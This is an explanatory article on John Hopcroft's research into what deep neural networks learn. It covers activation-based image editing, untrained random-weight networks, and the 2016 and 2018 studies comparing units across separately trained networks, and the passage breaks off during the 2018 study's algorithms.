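# John Hopcroft's research on what deep neural networks learn and why

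## Hopcroft's questions and his experiments with network activations

John Hopcroft, born in Seattle in 1939, is an American computer scientist who spent most of his career at Cornell University. He and Robert Tarjan won the 1986 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on the design and analysis of algorithms and data structures, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *John E. Hopcroft*. His textbooks on automata and algorithms became standard. In his seventies he began studying deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, and asked why they work.

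In *Research in deep learning*, Hopcroft (2019) explained his interest in these questions by comparing deep learning to earlier technologies. Airplanes flew before anyone had worked out aerodynamics, and internal combustion engines ran before thermodynamics. He argued that deep learning had reached the same stage. It was changing one application after another, but few people were explaining why it worked, and he suggested it might be time for a theory that universities could teach. He dated the change to 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photo recognition competition by a wide margin.

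Hopcroft became most interested in whether two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same images learn the same things. Two studies he co-authored, in 2016 and 2018, gave answers that appear to conflict. Before and alongside these studies, he and his colleagues at Cornell and in China ran experiments on what information a network's activations contain. He was one of several authors on each paper, usually listed last.

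### Inside a small image classifier

In 2017, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The deep learning revolution with John Hopcroft* reported that one of Hopcroft's students in China had trained a small two-layer network to recognize letters of the alphabet in black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that the first layer has 20 units and the second has 26, one per letter.

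Each first-layer unit (Hopcroft calls it a "gate" in his lectures) has its own weight for each of the 100 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The unit's activation for the image is this sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The second layer does much the same with the 20 activations in place of the pixels, and the network's answer is the letter whose unit produces the largest number.

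Running 1,000 images through the network produces a table of first-layer activations with 20 rows, one per unit, and 1,000 columns, one per image. Each column is an activation vector, the 20 numbers by which the layer represents one image, and can be treated as a point in a 20-dimensional activation space. Each row is a response vector, which records one unit's activations across all the images. The experiments in this section mostly use columns. Comparing units across two networks requires rows, which can be compared as long as both networks were given the same images.

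Training starts from random weights (the random initialization), so the network's answers are useless at first. An error function measures how far the network is from classifying each image correctly. Gradient descent computes which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats. Ordinary gradient descent uses every training image for each step, while stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen image or a small batch.

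Networks for photographs are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer, also called a channel, is a small filter, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image and produces a map of activations. Most of the experiments below use VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, wired like the letter network. Its standard version was trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. An activation vector in one of its last convolutional layers has 100,352 entries, because the layer has 512 channels and each produces a 14-by-14 map.

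### Changing a face by moving its activation vector

Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Manifold Traversal*, studied what information such a vector contains by editing one and turning the result back into a picture. They wanted to change an image's class, for instance from young face to old face, and leave everything else alone. Blending the pixels of a young face with those of an old one produces a double exposure, because realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel grids, and a straight line between two of them leaves that surface. The paper relies on a hypothesis of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that deep convolutional networks flatten the surface, so that a straight move in activation space still lands near a realistic picture.

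The method has three steps.

1. Pass the photograph through a trained 19-layer VGG network, along with 2,000 young faces and 2,000 old ones, and record the activations at three convolutional layers. For a 250-by-250 image this gives a vector of 1.67 million numbers.
2. Move the photograph's vector by adding a weighted combination of all the recorded vectors. A score guides the choice of weights: the vector's average similarity to the young faces minus its average similarity to the old ones, where similarity falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve. Lowering the score makes the vector "older". Lowering it without limit would carry the vector to a typical old face and lose the person, so the authors added a penalty proportional to the squared length of the move. The size of the penalty sets how far the face ages.
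3. Rebuild the picture. The network cannot run backwards, so gradient descent adjusts the pixels of an image until its activations match the moved vector. A further penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the result smooth.

On eight test faces, the method added wrinkles, grey hair and bags under the eyes, and barely changed clothing or background. When the researchers ran the same procedure on the raw pixels of a photograph of Harrison Ford, the result was clearly worse, so using the network did help. They also compared the aged faces with adversarial images, in which tiny pixel changes cause a classifier to mislabel the image. A classifier classified the person as old with high confidence in both kinds of image, but only the traversal images looked old to people.

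The evidence for all of this comes from looking at fairly few pictures. When the method turned brown hair blond, it sometimes turned the eyes blue as well, because it changes whatever differs between the two sets of photographs, whether or not the label covers it. When it turned a city skyline from day to night, it lit the windows but left the sky a daytime blue. Gardner and colleagues guessed that VGG hardly represents sky, because it was trained to recognize objects and sky is background. If so, the vector contains only what was useful for VGG's training task, and the method cannot edit anything else.

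### Pictures from untrained networks

If that guess is right, training matters a good deal. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) tested how well this kind of image generation works without training. They kept the VGG-19 architecture, replaced every weight with a random draw from a narrow Gaussian distribution, and compared the result with the trained network on three tasks.

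The first was rebuilding an image from its activations, starting from white noise. The untrained network did this better. From one of the last convolutional layers, it produced better images within 100 iterations than the trained network did after 2,000. From the fifth pooling layer (a stage that shrinks the maps), the trained network could rarely recover even contours.

The second task was synthesizing textures. Leon Gatys and colleagues had introduced a method that describes a texture by how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places, then searches for a new image with the same pairwise values. They had tried it with random weights and got only noise. Kun He and colleagues suspected that the layers had been badly balanced, so they rescaled each layer's contribution automatically and, with random weights, got textures almost indistinguishable from the originals.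 The trained network still did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns such as stacked cargo.

The third task, style transfer, combines the methods of the first two. The generated image has to match a photograph's activations for content and a painting's channel pairings for style. Using a photograph of a university building and five well-known artworks, the untrained network produced pictures comparable to the trained network's, though the lines in the trained network's pictures were slightly smoother.

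The main network's random weights were selected, though only very mildly. The researchers built the layers in order, drew several sets of weights for each, and kept the set that best rebuilt a picture of a monkey. Random weights with no selection also rebuilt images better than the trained network did, but less consistently.

Hopcroft and his colleagues concluded that if an untrained network yields the same visualization, the visualization reflects the architecture and not the training. This seems right, and it applies to the aged faces in Deep Manifold Traversal. A random network does the rebuilding step at least as well as a trained one, so whatever the trained weights contributed must lie in the step that moves the vector, in the existence of a direction that corresponds to "older". They named this kind of image morphing as a promising next task for random networks, but did not try it.

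In a follow-up, *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) asked why training should make images harder to rebuild from activations. They attached a deconvolutional network, the decoder, to the output of a convolutional network and trained it on ImageNet to turn activations back into the original image. The convolutional network was either VGG-16 or AlexNet, with trained or random weights. The decoder learned faster with random weights and reached a slightly lower error. For VGG-16, the gap widened with depth, as the error rose steeply in the deeper layers of the trained network but only slowly in the random one. For AlexNet, they compared how well the decoders handled new images at only one layer and found almost no difference between trained and random weights.

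Their explanation is that a network trained to classify discards details that don't help it classify. A random network hasn't been trained to select any details, so it passes nearly all of them along. On this account, the blur in a picture reconstructed from a trained network is a result of learning.

Hopcroft and his co-authors then left the decoder untrained too, so the whole system had random weights. It still produced recognizable images, in shades of grey, from the first three groups of layers, and a very rough outline from the fourth. Quality rose as they increased the number of channels from 4 to 2,048. For a slightly simplified network, they proved that as the number of channels grows without limit, each output pixel converges to a constant times a weighted root-sum-of-squares of the input pixels in the patch that feeds it. In other words, the random network computes a kind of local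 blur. This largely explains the result, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so a blurred photograph resembles the original. Larger filters blur more. The proof is also the kind of theorem about deep networks that they had hoped random weights would allow. They wrote in 2016 that theorems might be impossible with trained weights.

### What dimension is the cat manifold?

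If architecture explains so many of the pictures, the question is what training adds. In his lectures from 2017 to 2019, Hopcroft split this question into smaller ones, and he and his colleagues had begun making measurements to answer some of them.

One of Hopcroft's questions concerned the set of all activation vectors that a network produces for images of cats. Researchers often remarked that this "cat manifold" has low dimension, meaning that a few independent directions account for the ways one cat picture can differ from another, and Hopcroft wanted to know how many. The activation vectors from a thousand real cat photographs were too far apart to reveal the local shape of the surface, so the team generated closer ones. In *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017) took a photograph that VGG-19 confidently labelled a Persian cat, made thousands of copies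 with slight random noise, and kept those that the network still labelled Persian cat with probability above 0.99. They stacked the activation vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which gives a list of values measuring how far the data spread along each independent direction. At one point in the list the values fell by a factor of more than 100,000, and the number of values before that drop is the dimension.

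| Layer of VGG-19 | Size of activation space | Persian cat | Container ship | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of fifth convolutional group | 100,352 | 59,946 | 58,329 | 62,540 |
| Last layer of fifth convolutional group | 100,352 | 29,834 | 25,267 | 30,862 |
| Fifth pooling layer | 25,088 | 8,358 | 8,851 | 10,816 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 1,580 | 1,577 | 2,163 |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 1,506 | 1,691 | 1,887 |
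| Output layer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Zhang and colleagues read this as support for the low-dimensional view. The dimension falls along the network, and it halves within the fifth group while the space stays the same size. But 1,506 directions out of 4,096 is not low in any everyday sense, and noise pushes an image in directions that have little to do with how cats vary. The sharp drop may also come from units that output zero for the photograph and for every noisy copy. These units contribute no direction, so the method could in part be counting the units that are switched on. Consistent with this, the only layer without a drop was the output layer, which in VGG has no cut-off at zero.

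*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated the dimension from the images themselves, found that it was unexpectedly low for natural images, and presented evidence that networks exploit this. In theory, the number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension and does not depend on the dimension of the space around it. If the manifold of cat images had 1,500 dimensions, no data set would be large enough to learn it, so the count from noisy copies is probably not the dimension that determines how many examples a network needs.

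Hopcroft said in 2019 that the measurement was awkward because nobody has a mathematical definition of the set of cat images, and he suggested this might be why deep learning research was so experimental. In the most concrete version of his call for a theory, he proposed inventing categories that do have definitions. He began with a two-dimensional family of images of the letter T in a 100-dimensional space, and wanted to reach asymmetric manifolds of about 200 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space. If networks trained on these behaved as they do on ordinary photographs, researchers could prove and teach theorems about the invented categories.

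### Fooled classifiers and better minima

A small change to almost any image can make a network assign it to any chosen category. Hopcroft suspected that geometry was the cause. In his 2019 slides, he asked whether a space can be divided into 100 categories so that nearly every point in each is very close to a point in each of the other 99. Although this looks impossible in the plane, it is easy on a sphere in a high-dimensional space, because nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to any given equator.

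Bands parallel to the equator show that categories can be large and still lie close to one another almost everywhere. In 10,000 dimensions, a random point on a sphere of radius 1 typically lies about 0.01 above or below a given equator. If we divide the sphere into 100 bands of equal area, almost every point is within about 0.05 of every other band, while two random points lie about 1.4 apart.

Hopcroft concluded cautiously that fooling "may be a fundamental issue" for deep networks. The argument shows that such a partition exists, but not that training produces one. Images are also not scattered evenly over a sphere. If they lie near a low-dimensional surface, the relevant geometry could be quite different.

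Another of Hopcroft's questions was about training. In his example, the error function adds up terms for 100,000 images and depends on a million weights. Stochastic gradient descent uses one term at a time, which he said was 10,000 times faster, yet it usually settles in a much better local minimum, a point from which no small change of weights reduces the error. His slide on this ends with the word "WHY?". A year earlier, in *An Introduction to AI and Deep Learning*, Hopcroft (2018) had observed that broad minima, where the error stays low when the weights shift a little, seem to be better. One possible explanation is that steps based on a single image are erratic, and so more likely to leave a narrow minimum than a broad one, but the slides don't answer the question.

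### Shape and function

In 2017 Hopcroft also described a limit of deep learning to the physicist Nana Liu, who wrote up their conversation for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. He said that deep learning is pattern recognition, which deals with the shape of an object in an image and does not abstract the object's function. In his example, a network could recognize a bicycle but could not work out that the seat is for sitting on. When Liu asked whether more data would help, Hopcroft said that even videos of people riding would not, whereas a person who had never seen a bicycle would work it out. He repeated the point in his 2018 lecture and added that "another revolution in 40 years" might change this.

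The remark was a fair description of image classifiers like VGG, but as a forecast it held for less than a decade. In *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained on images and text which part of an object people use for a given action. The model correctly gave the seat for sitting on a bicycle, but wrongly gave the pedal for pushing a bicycle and the headboard for sitting on a bed.

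Such mistakes may come more from choosing the wrong part than from not knowing what parts are for. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) showed eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, pictures of 19 objects with moving parts and asked what motion a robot should apply. When the models had to choose the part themselves, they were right 16 to 47 percent of the time, worse than always answering "pull". For example, they explained how to pick up a camera when the scored part was its button. When the question named the part, accuracy rose to between 68 and 95 percent.

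These models may have learned about bicycle seats from text without having to infer anything from pictures, so video is a better test of Hopcroft's claim. The evidence from video also counts against it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 could recognize what can be done with objects and simulate the use of tools, without explicit training for either.

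### What single gates learn

Hopcroft's remaining questions in the lectures are about individual gates. He asks what one gate learns, how the second layer's learning differs from the first's, and how it changes during training. He also asks whether the gates of two networks learn the same things if the networks start from different weights or train on different photographs.

While the student was training the small letter network, three gates began to learn the same thing. A few iterations later, two of them switched to learning something else. Liu asked how the two gates could have "realised" that they were redundant.

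Gradient descent could explain this without the gates having realised anything. It corrects a unit according to its incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights, which determine how its activation affects the answer. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights always receive identical corrections. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, makes the general point that stochastic gradient descent cannot separate two neurons once they have become equivalent. Hopcroft's three gates must therefore have been only near-copies. With slightly different outgoing weights, they would have received different corrections, and once the feature they shared was well covered, the remaining errors would have come from letters that feature could not distinguish. This is a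 plausible account of one anecdote, but nobody seems to have tested it on the network in question. The talk also raises the question of whether training from a random start can pull units together until they coincide, the opposite of what the student saw.

Hopcroft's 2018 slides include a table that scores eight gates of one network against eight gates of another. Most of the 64 scores are within 0.06 of zero. The highest, 0.29, is between the eighth gate of the first network and the third gate of the second. If gates in both networks learned the same things, one would expect a single high score in every row, but eight gates from one pair of networks are too few to show whether they did.

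## Evidence that networks learn much in common: the 2016 study

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the same kind of comparison as Hopcroft's eight-by-eight table, but on networks with hundreds of units in a layer. They presented the paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2016, with Hopcroft as last author. They started from the observation that networks with different random initializations usually end up about equally accurate. These networks might learn very different features or much the same ones, and they call the second case convergent learning. The term covers both individual units that are similar across networks and groups of units that span similar subspaces, meaning that weighted sums of either group's response vectors produce nearly the same set of results.

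### Four networks and a correlation

The researchers trained four networks with the AlexNet design on ImageNet, each from a different random initialization. Each network had five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers. Their top-1 accuracies, the share of validation images for which the network ranked the correct label first, were 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84%. The original AlexNet split some layers into halves that ran on separate processors and were only partly connected. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping among the units would come from training rather than from the architecture.

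The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the fifth unit of one network to resemble the fifth unit of another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings for the network VGG-16 at about 10 to the power 35,160. To judge how similar two networks are, researchers first have to work out which units correspond.

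To do this, Li and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and recorded every unit's response vector. In a convolutional layer, this vector has one entry for each position on the unit's map in each image. For unit i of one network and unit j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

r(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the two units' activations at the same position in the same image, μ is a unit's mean activation, σ is its standard deviation, and E is the average over all images and positions. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

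They chose correlation because it ignores scale. Within one layer, the most active units had average activations ten to a hundred times those of the least active. Two units can detect the same edge and differ only in the size of their outputs, and the next layer's weights can make up for that difference.

### Two ways to pair units

The correlations between two networks form a table with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second. Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit of the first network with the unit that has the highest correlation in its row, even if that unit is already paired with another. Matching gives every unit a different partner and uses the pairing with the highest total correlation.

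An invented example with three units in each network shows the difference.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, for a total correlation of 2.4, and leaves B3 without a partner. Under matching, B1 can have only one partner, and the best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.9. The correlation for A2 drops from 0.8 to 0.3, although B1 in the second network is much like it.

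Li and colleagues suspected that this happens in real networks. One network might use six filters to span a subspace of human faces and another might use five. Matching would then pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one.

The paper credits the matching to the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm of 1973, but that algorithm can't by itself find the matching with the highest total correlation. Hopcroft and Karp's *An n^5/2 Algorithm for Maximum Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* addresses a problem in which each cell of a table is either occupied or unoccupied, and the aim is to choose as many occupied cells as possible with no two in the same row or column. The cells have no weights, so if every pair in the example above is allowed, the algorithm has no basis for choosing among the six one-to-one pairings, which all contain three pairs. Finding the highest total correlation is a different task,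 the linear assignment problem. *REPAIR* (2022), which reuses the 2016 method, names the Hungarian algorithm as a way to solve it.

The researchers' code suggests that they used a matching method due to Jack Edmonds, and that the credit to Hopcroft–Karp is probably a slip. The demonstration that Li (2016) released under the paper's title requires NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. In an older version of NetworkX, *max_weight_matching* handles weights by Edmonds's method, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of units. The times in the notebook that Li and colleagues published with the code fit this well. Matching took 11 seconds for the 96 units of conv1 and about 700 seconds for the 384 units of conv4, which is 63 times as long, and a cubic method predicts 64. The slip doesn't seem to affect the results, because a method that ignored the weights would hardly have found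 one-to-one partners with an average correlation of 0.66, as this one did in conv1.

### How many units have a counterpart

The table shows the results for one pair of networks, Net1 and Net2. The averages and the share of identical pairings are from the notebook, and the last column is from the paper.

| Layer | Units | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, matching | Same partner under both | No partner above 0.5 |
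|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% | 75% |

In conv1, the semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. To see what the units detect, the researchers displayed the image patches that activate each one most strongly. The patches for the best-matched pairs looked nearly identical, but the worst-matched units had no visible counterpart. In every layer, more than half the units had the same partner under both methods. When the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as for A2 in the example.

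Agreement falls steeply with depth. In conv4, only about 30 of the 384 units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. That is a fairly low threshold, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. According to the paper's text, conv1 and conv5 have the best matches, and the layers between them are harder to match. The figures don't support this for conv5, where correlations are slightly higher than in conv4 but lower than in conv2 or conv3.

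Because correlation detects only linear relations, Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reveals about the other's, even if the relation is nonlinear. They estimated it from 60,000 random samples, sorted into bins. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was good enough. That is reasonable for conv1 and conv2, the only layers for which they showed this check. A nonlinear relation would matter more in conv4, where correlation found hardly any partners.

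### Predicting one unit from several

A unit that matches no single unit in the other network may still correspond to a combination of units. To look for such combinations, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer that predicts each unit of Net2 as a weighted sum of units in the same layer of Net1. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each sum has a single term.

Training minimized the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training drives a weight to zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger constant leaves fewer units in each sum. The table gives the average error for several values of the constant.

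| Layer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 removed most of the weights and barely raised the error. With a slightly larger penalty of about 0.0025 in conv1, the mapping used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit, with an error of 0.235. In conv2, a penalty of 0.001 reduced the average to 2.5 units. The notebook includes a conv1 unit that the mapping predicts from three others, with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the first two.

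The largest penalty should push almost every weight to zero, and the error there is close to 0.5 in all five layers, so always guessing a unit's average would score roughly 0.5. Compared with that baseline, the sparse mapping explained about half the variance in conv1 but less than a quarter in conv2, where the error was 0.392. Predictions from a few conv2 units were therefore about as accurate as predictions from all 256, but both were poor.

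The mapping did badly for conv3 to conv5 even without a penalty, "for reasons we do not yet fully understand", and the researchers did not pursue those layers further. They suggested that the networks' representations might really be different, or that training might have failed to find the best mapping.

The study's numbers suggest that the mapping layer was poorly trained. The best linear prediction from a partner with correlation r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. The one-to-one partners in conv5 have an average correlation of 0.385, so predicting each unit from its partner alone would give an error of at most about 0.43. The mapping layer could have used those same weights, but its error without a penalty was 0.484. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the deeper layers share subspaces.

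### Groups of units

The mapping weights show which units help predict which, but they don't divide the units into groups, so Li and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to conv1. They joined the two units with the largest weight between them, treated the pair as one item, and repeated this with average weights until all the units were in one cluster. Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network. Li and colleagues also show two larger clusters, each with four units from Net1 and four from Net2, which they describe as four-dimensional subspaces.

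The researchers also applied spectral clustering directly to the correlations within each network and between the two. This method treats the units as a graph, with links between correlated units, and cuts the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. In conv1, it grouped units from both networks that detect diagonal edges in the same direction. In conv2, one cluster had four units from Net1 and three from Net2 that respond to green objects, and another had three units from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. The green cluster is an example of what the researchers had suspected with faces, since one-to-one matching has to leave one of Net1's four units without a counterpart in the group.

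These clusters are suggestive, but the paper shows mainly the best ones, and some of the others contained units from only one network. Even when units in a cluster respond to similar images, that doesn't establish that the two networks' groups span the same subspace. Showing this would require reconstructing each unit from the other network's group and measuring the error. The 2018 study described the approach as somewhat heuristic for reasons like these.

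### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used the pairings and the mapping layer to address the old question of whether networks store features in local or distributed codes. In a local code, one unit stands for one feature. The conference talk, also titled *Convergent Learning* (2016), begins with the extreme case, a "grandmother neuron" that would respond only to one's grandmother. In a distributed code, a feature is spread over many units, and no unit represents much by itself.

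Comparing networks can help to tell these codes apart. If a layer's units only had to span a large subspace together, many different sets of units would do equally well, and nothing would lead two networks to learn the same set. Predicting a unit in one network would then require a combination of many units in the other. Close one-to-one matches therefore suggest a local code, in which something about the task or the training leads different networks to learn the same units. Units that match no single unit in the other network but can be predicted from a few suggest a slightly distributed code. Li and colleagues found both patterns in conv1 and conv2.

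A more direct test is to randomly rotate the axes of a network's activation space, which mixes the units together, and see whether two networks then align less well. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applied this test to pairs of language models trained from different random seeds. The original axes had almost no advantage over rotated ones before training, but the advantage grew during training, mostly after the first 30,000 steps. In these models at least, individual axes carry some meaning, and most of it is learned.

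### How far the four conclusions hold

The paper ends with four main findings, which in the researchers' terms are roughly as follows.

1. Multiple networks learn some features reliably, but they don't learn others consistently.
2. Units learn to span low-dimensional subspaces. The subspaces are common to multiple networks, but the specific basis vectors (here, the individual units) are not.
3. The representation is a mix of a local code and "slightly, but not fully, distributed codes" across several units.
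4. Average activations vary considerably within a network, but their distribution is almost identical across networks.

The 2016 study gives strong evidence that some features recur, at least in conv1 and conv2, but weaker evidence that others do not. A unit with no close partner may correspond to several units of the other network, or to a unit in a different layer. The study compared only units in the same layer, and Ainsworth and colleagues note that networks can move features between layers. To test whether the unmatched units matter, Hopcroft and his coauthors proposed removing them and measuring the change in performance, but left this for future work.

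The claim about shared subspaces is broader than the results behind it. The mapping layer worked well only in conv1 and partly in conv2, and the clusters shown came mainly from those layers. The finding about the mix of codes has the same limit, which the paper states in its main text but not in its list of findings.

The finding that average activations are similar across networks applies to their overall spread, not to individual units. The two most active conv1 units in Net1 respond to plain patches of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active units in Net2 or Net3 do. In conv2, the most active unit's average ranged from 49 to 120 across the four networks. The abstract in the conference record for Li and colleagues' paper lists only the other three findings.

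These results come from one architecture and one dataset. The researchers trained four networks, but their detailed pairings are between just two. They also reported no comparison with untrained networks, so some of the agreement in conv1 could come from the photographs and the architecture alone. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, a later audit of dozens of vision models, notes that such studies typically use a handful of models, one dataset and one measure of alignment.

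When several machines train copies of a network, averaging the copies' weights tends to work badly, and Li and colleagues thought it might help to find the corresponding units first. Ainsworth and colleagues later tried this on separately trained networks. They reordered one network's units to line up with the other's, then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. One of their three methods for reordering was activation matching much like that of the 2016 paper. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found a reordering that let them blend the weights in any proportion with no rise in error. One-to-one correspondence can therefore be good enough to merge two networks, even if many individual pairs are imperfect. On ImageNet, reordering helped considerably, but the blends were still worse than the original networks. Ainsworth and colleagues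 suspected that wider networks would reduce this gap.

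## Evidence that networks learn little in common: the 2018 study

Li and colleagues used a different technique for each kind of correspondence: correlation for single units, a sparse mapping for predicting one unit from several, and clustering for groups. Wang, Hu and colleagues, again with Hopcroft as last author, called this approach "somewhat heuristic", especially for groups, in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (NeurIPS 2018). They tried to derive everything from a single definition of similarity, and using it they found almost no similarity between separately trained networks in most convolutional layers.

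### What counts as a match

Wang and colleagues based their definition on the fact that a unit in the next layer receives only a weighted sum of a layer's activations, plus a constant. Suppose a group of units X in one network and a group Y in another have response vectors that span the same subspace. Then for any weights on X, some weights on Y give the same sum for every image, so the next layer can get the same information from either group. They concluded that two such groups have essentially learned the same representation, even if no unit in X resembles any unit in Y.

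Exact equality is too much to ask of real networks, so the definition includes a tolerance ε, between 0 and 1. The groups X and Y form a match if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε·|z_x| for every unit x in X, and

dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε·|z_y| for every unit y in Y.

Here z_x is the response vector of unit x, |z_x| is its length, and dist is the distance from z_x to the nearest weighted sum of the other group's response vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, ε² is the largest share of |z_x|² that the other group may fail to reproduce. That share is 9% at ε = 0.3 and 25% at ε = 0.5.

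Merging two matches always gives another match, because adding units to a group never moves its span farther from a given vector. Merging all the matches between two layers therefore gives a single largest one, the maximum match. The similarity score is the fraction of the two layers' units that belong to the maximum match.

The score doesn't show whether the layers agree unit by unit or only as a whole. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues defined a simple match as a non-empty match that is not a union of smaller matches. Their Decomposition Theorem states that every match is a union of simple matches. A match that isn't simple is by definition a union of smaller ones, and the splitting has to stop because there are finitely many units. If two layers have many simple matches with one unit from each network, the networks have learned the same individual features. If all the simple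 matches are large, the networks differ at least in the details.

Unlike prime factors, simple matches can overlap, and a match may decompose into them in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, the first network has response vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first units of the two networks match. All four units together also match, because each network's pair spans the whole plane. But the second units don't match each other, so the four-unit match is simple even though it contains a smaller simple match.

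### The algorithm on a small example

To find the maximum match, the algorithm starts with every unit in both layers and removes any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce within the tolerance. It repeats this until no more units need to be removed.

Suppose network X has two units with response vectors x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 0), and network Y has y₁ = (1, 0, 0) and y₂ = (0, 0.71, 0.71). All four vectors have length 1, apart from rounding. With ε = 0.5, the steps are as follows.

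1. Weighted sums of Y's vectors all have the form (a, b, b). This includes x₁, so x₁ stays. The closest such vector to x₂ is (0, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71, so the algorithm removes x₂.
2. Weighted sums of what remains in X have the form (a, 0, 0). This includes y₁, so y₁ stays. The closest such vector to y₂ is the zero vector, at a distance of 1, so the algorithm removes y₂.
3. The remaining units, x₁ and y₁, reproduce each other exactly, and the algorithm stops.

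The maximum match contains two of the four units, so the score is 0.5. With ε = 0.75, x₂ stays because its distance of 0.71 is within the tolerance. Since x₂ stays, y₂ is also 0.71 away from X's span, and it stays too. The score is then 1, and the maximum match is the union of two simple matches, x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂.

The paper's listing differs slightly from this procedure. It skips the check on Y if the first pass removes nothing from X, and it compares distances with ε itself, which is equivalent only for vectors of length 1. Neither difference changes the result here.

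A small change in the tolerance ε doubled the score in this example, so a score means little unless ε is given with it. One NIPS reviewer of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) asked how to interpret ε and how large a maximum match must be for two layers to count as similar. The paper sets no threshold but plots the score for several values of ε.

The score also depends on the individual units, not only on the subspace they span. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, lists the score as "maximum matching similarity" and incorrectly describes it as unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of a layer's units. Suppose we replace y₁ and y₂ in the example with (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, −0.5, −0.5), which span the same plane. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm again removes x₂. Both new units are 0.71 away from what remains of X, so it removes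 them too, and x₁ is left with nothing to match. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.

### When the search is fast

Finding the maximum match takes polynomial time, meaning the running time is at most a fixed power of the input size. Every round except the last removes at least one unit, so there can't be many rounds.

Finding the simple matches is harder. Wang and colleagues proved that the simple matches are exactly the minimal matches of individual units. A minimal match of unit v is a match that contains v and has no smaller match containing v inside it. To find one, their second algorithm starts from the maximum match and tries deleting each unit in turn. After each deletion, it recomputes the maximum match among the remaining units and keeps the deletion if v is still in that match. This algorithm also runs in polynomial time.

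A unit may have several minimal matches, however, and the time needed to find them all grows exponentially with their number. Wang and colleagues proved that each unit has at most one, and that the full search takes polynomial time, in two cases:

- The matches are exact (ε = 0), and within each network no unit's response vector is a weighted sum of the others'.
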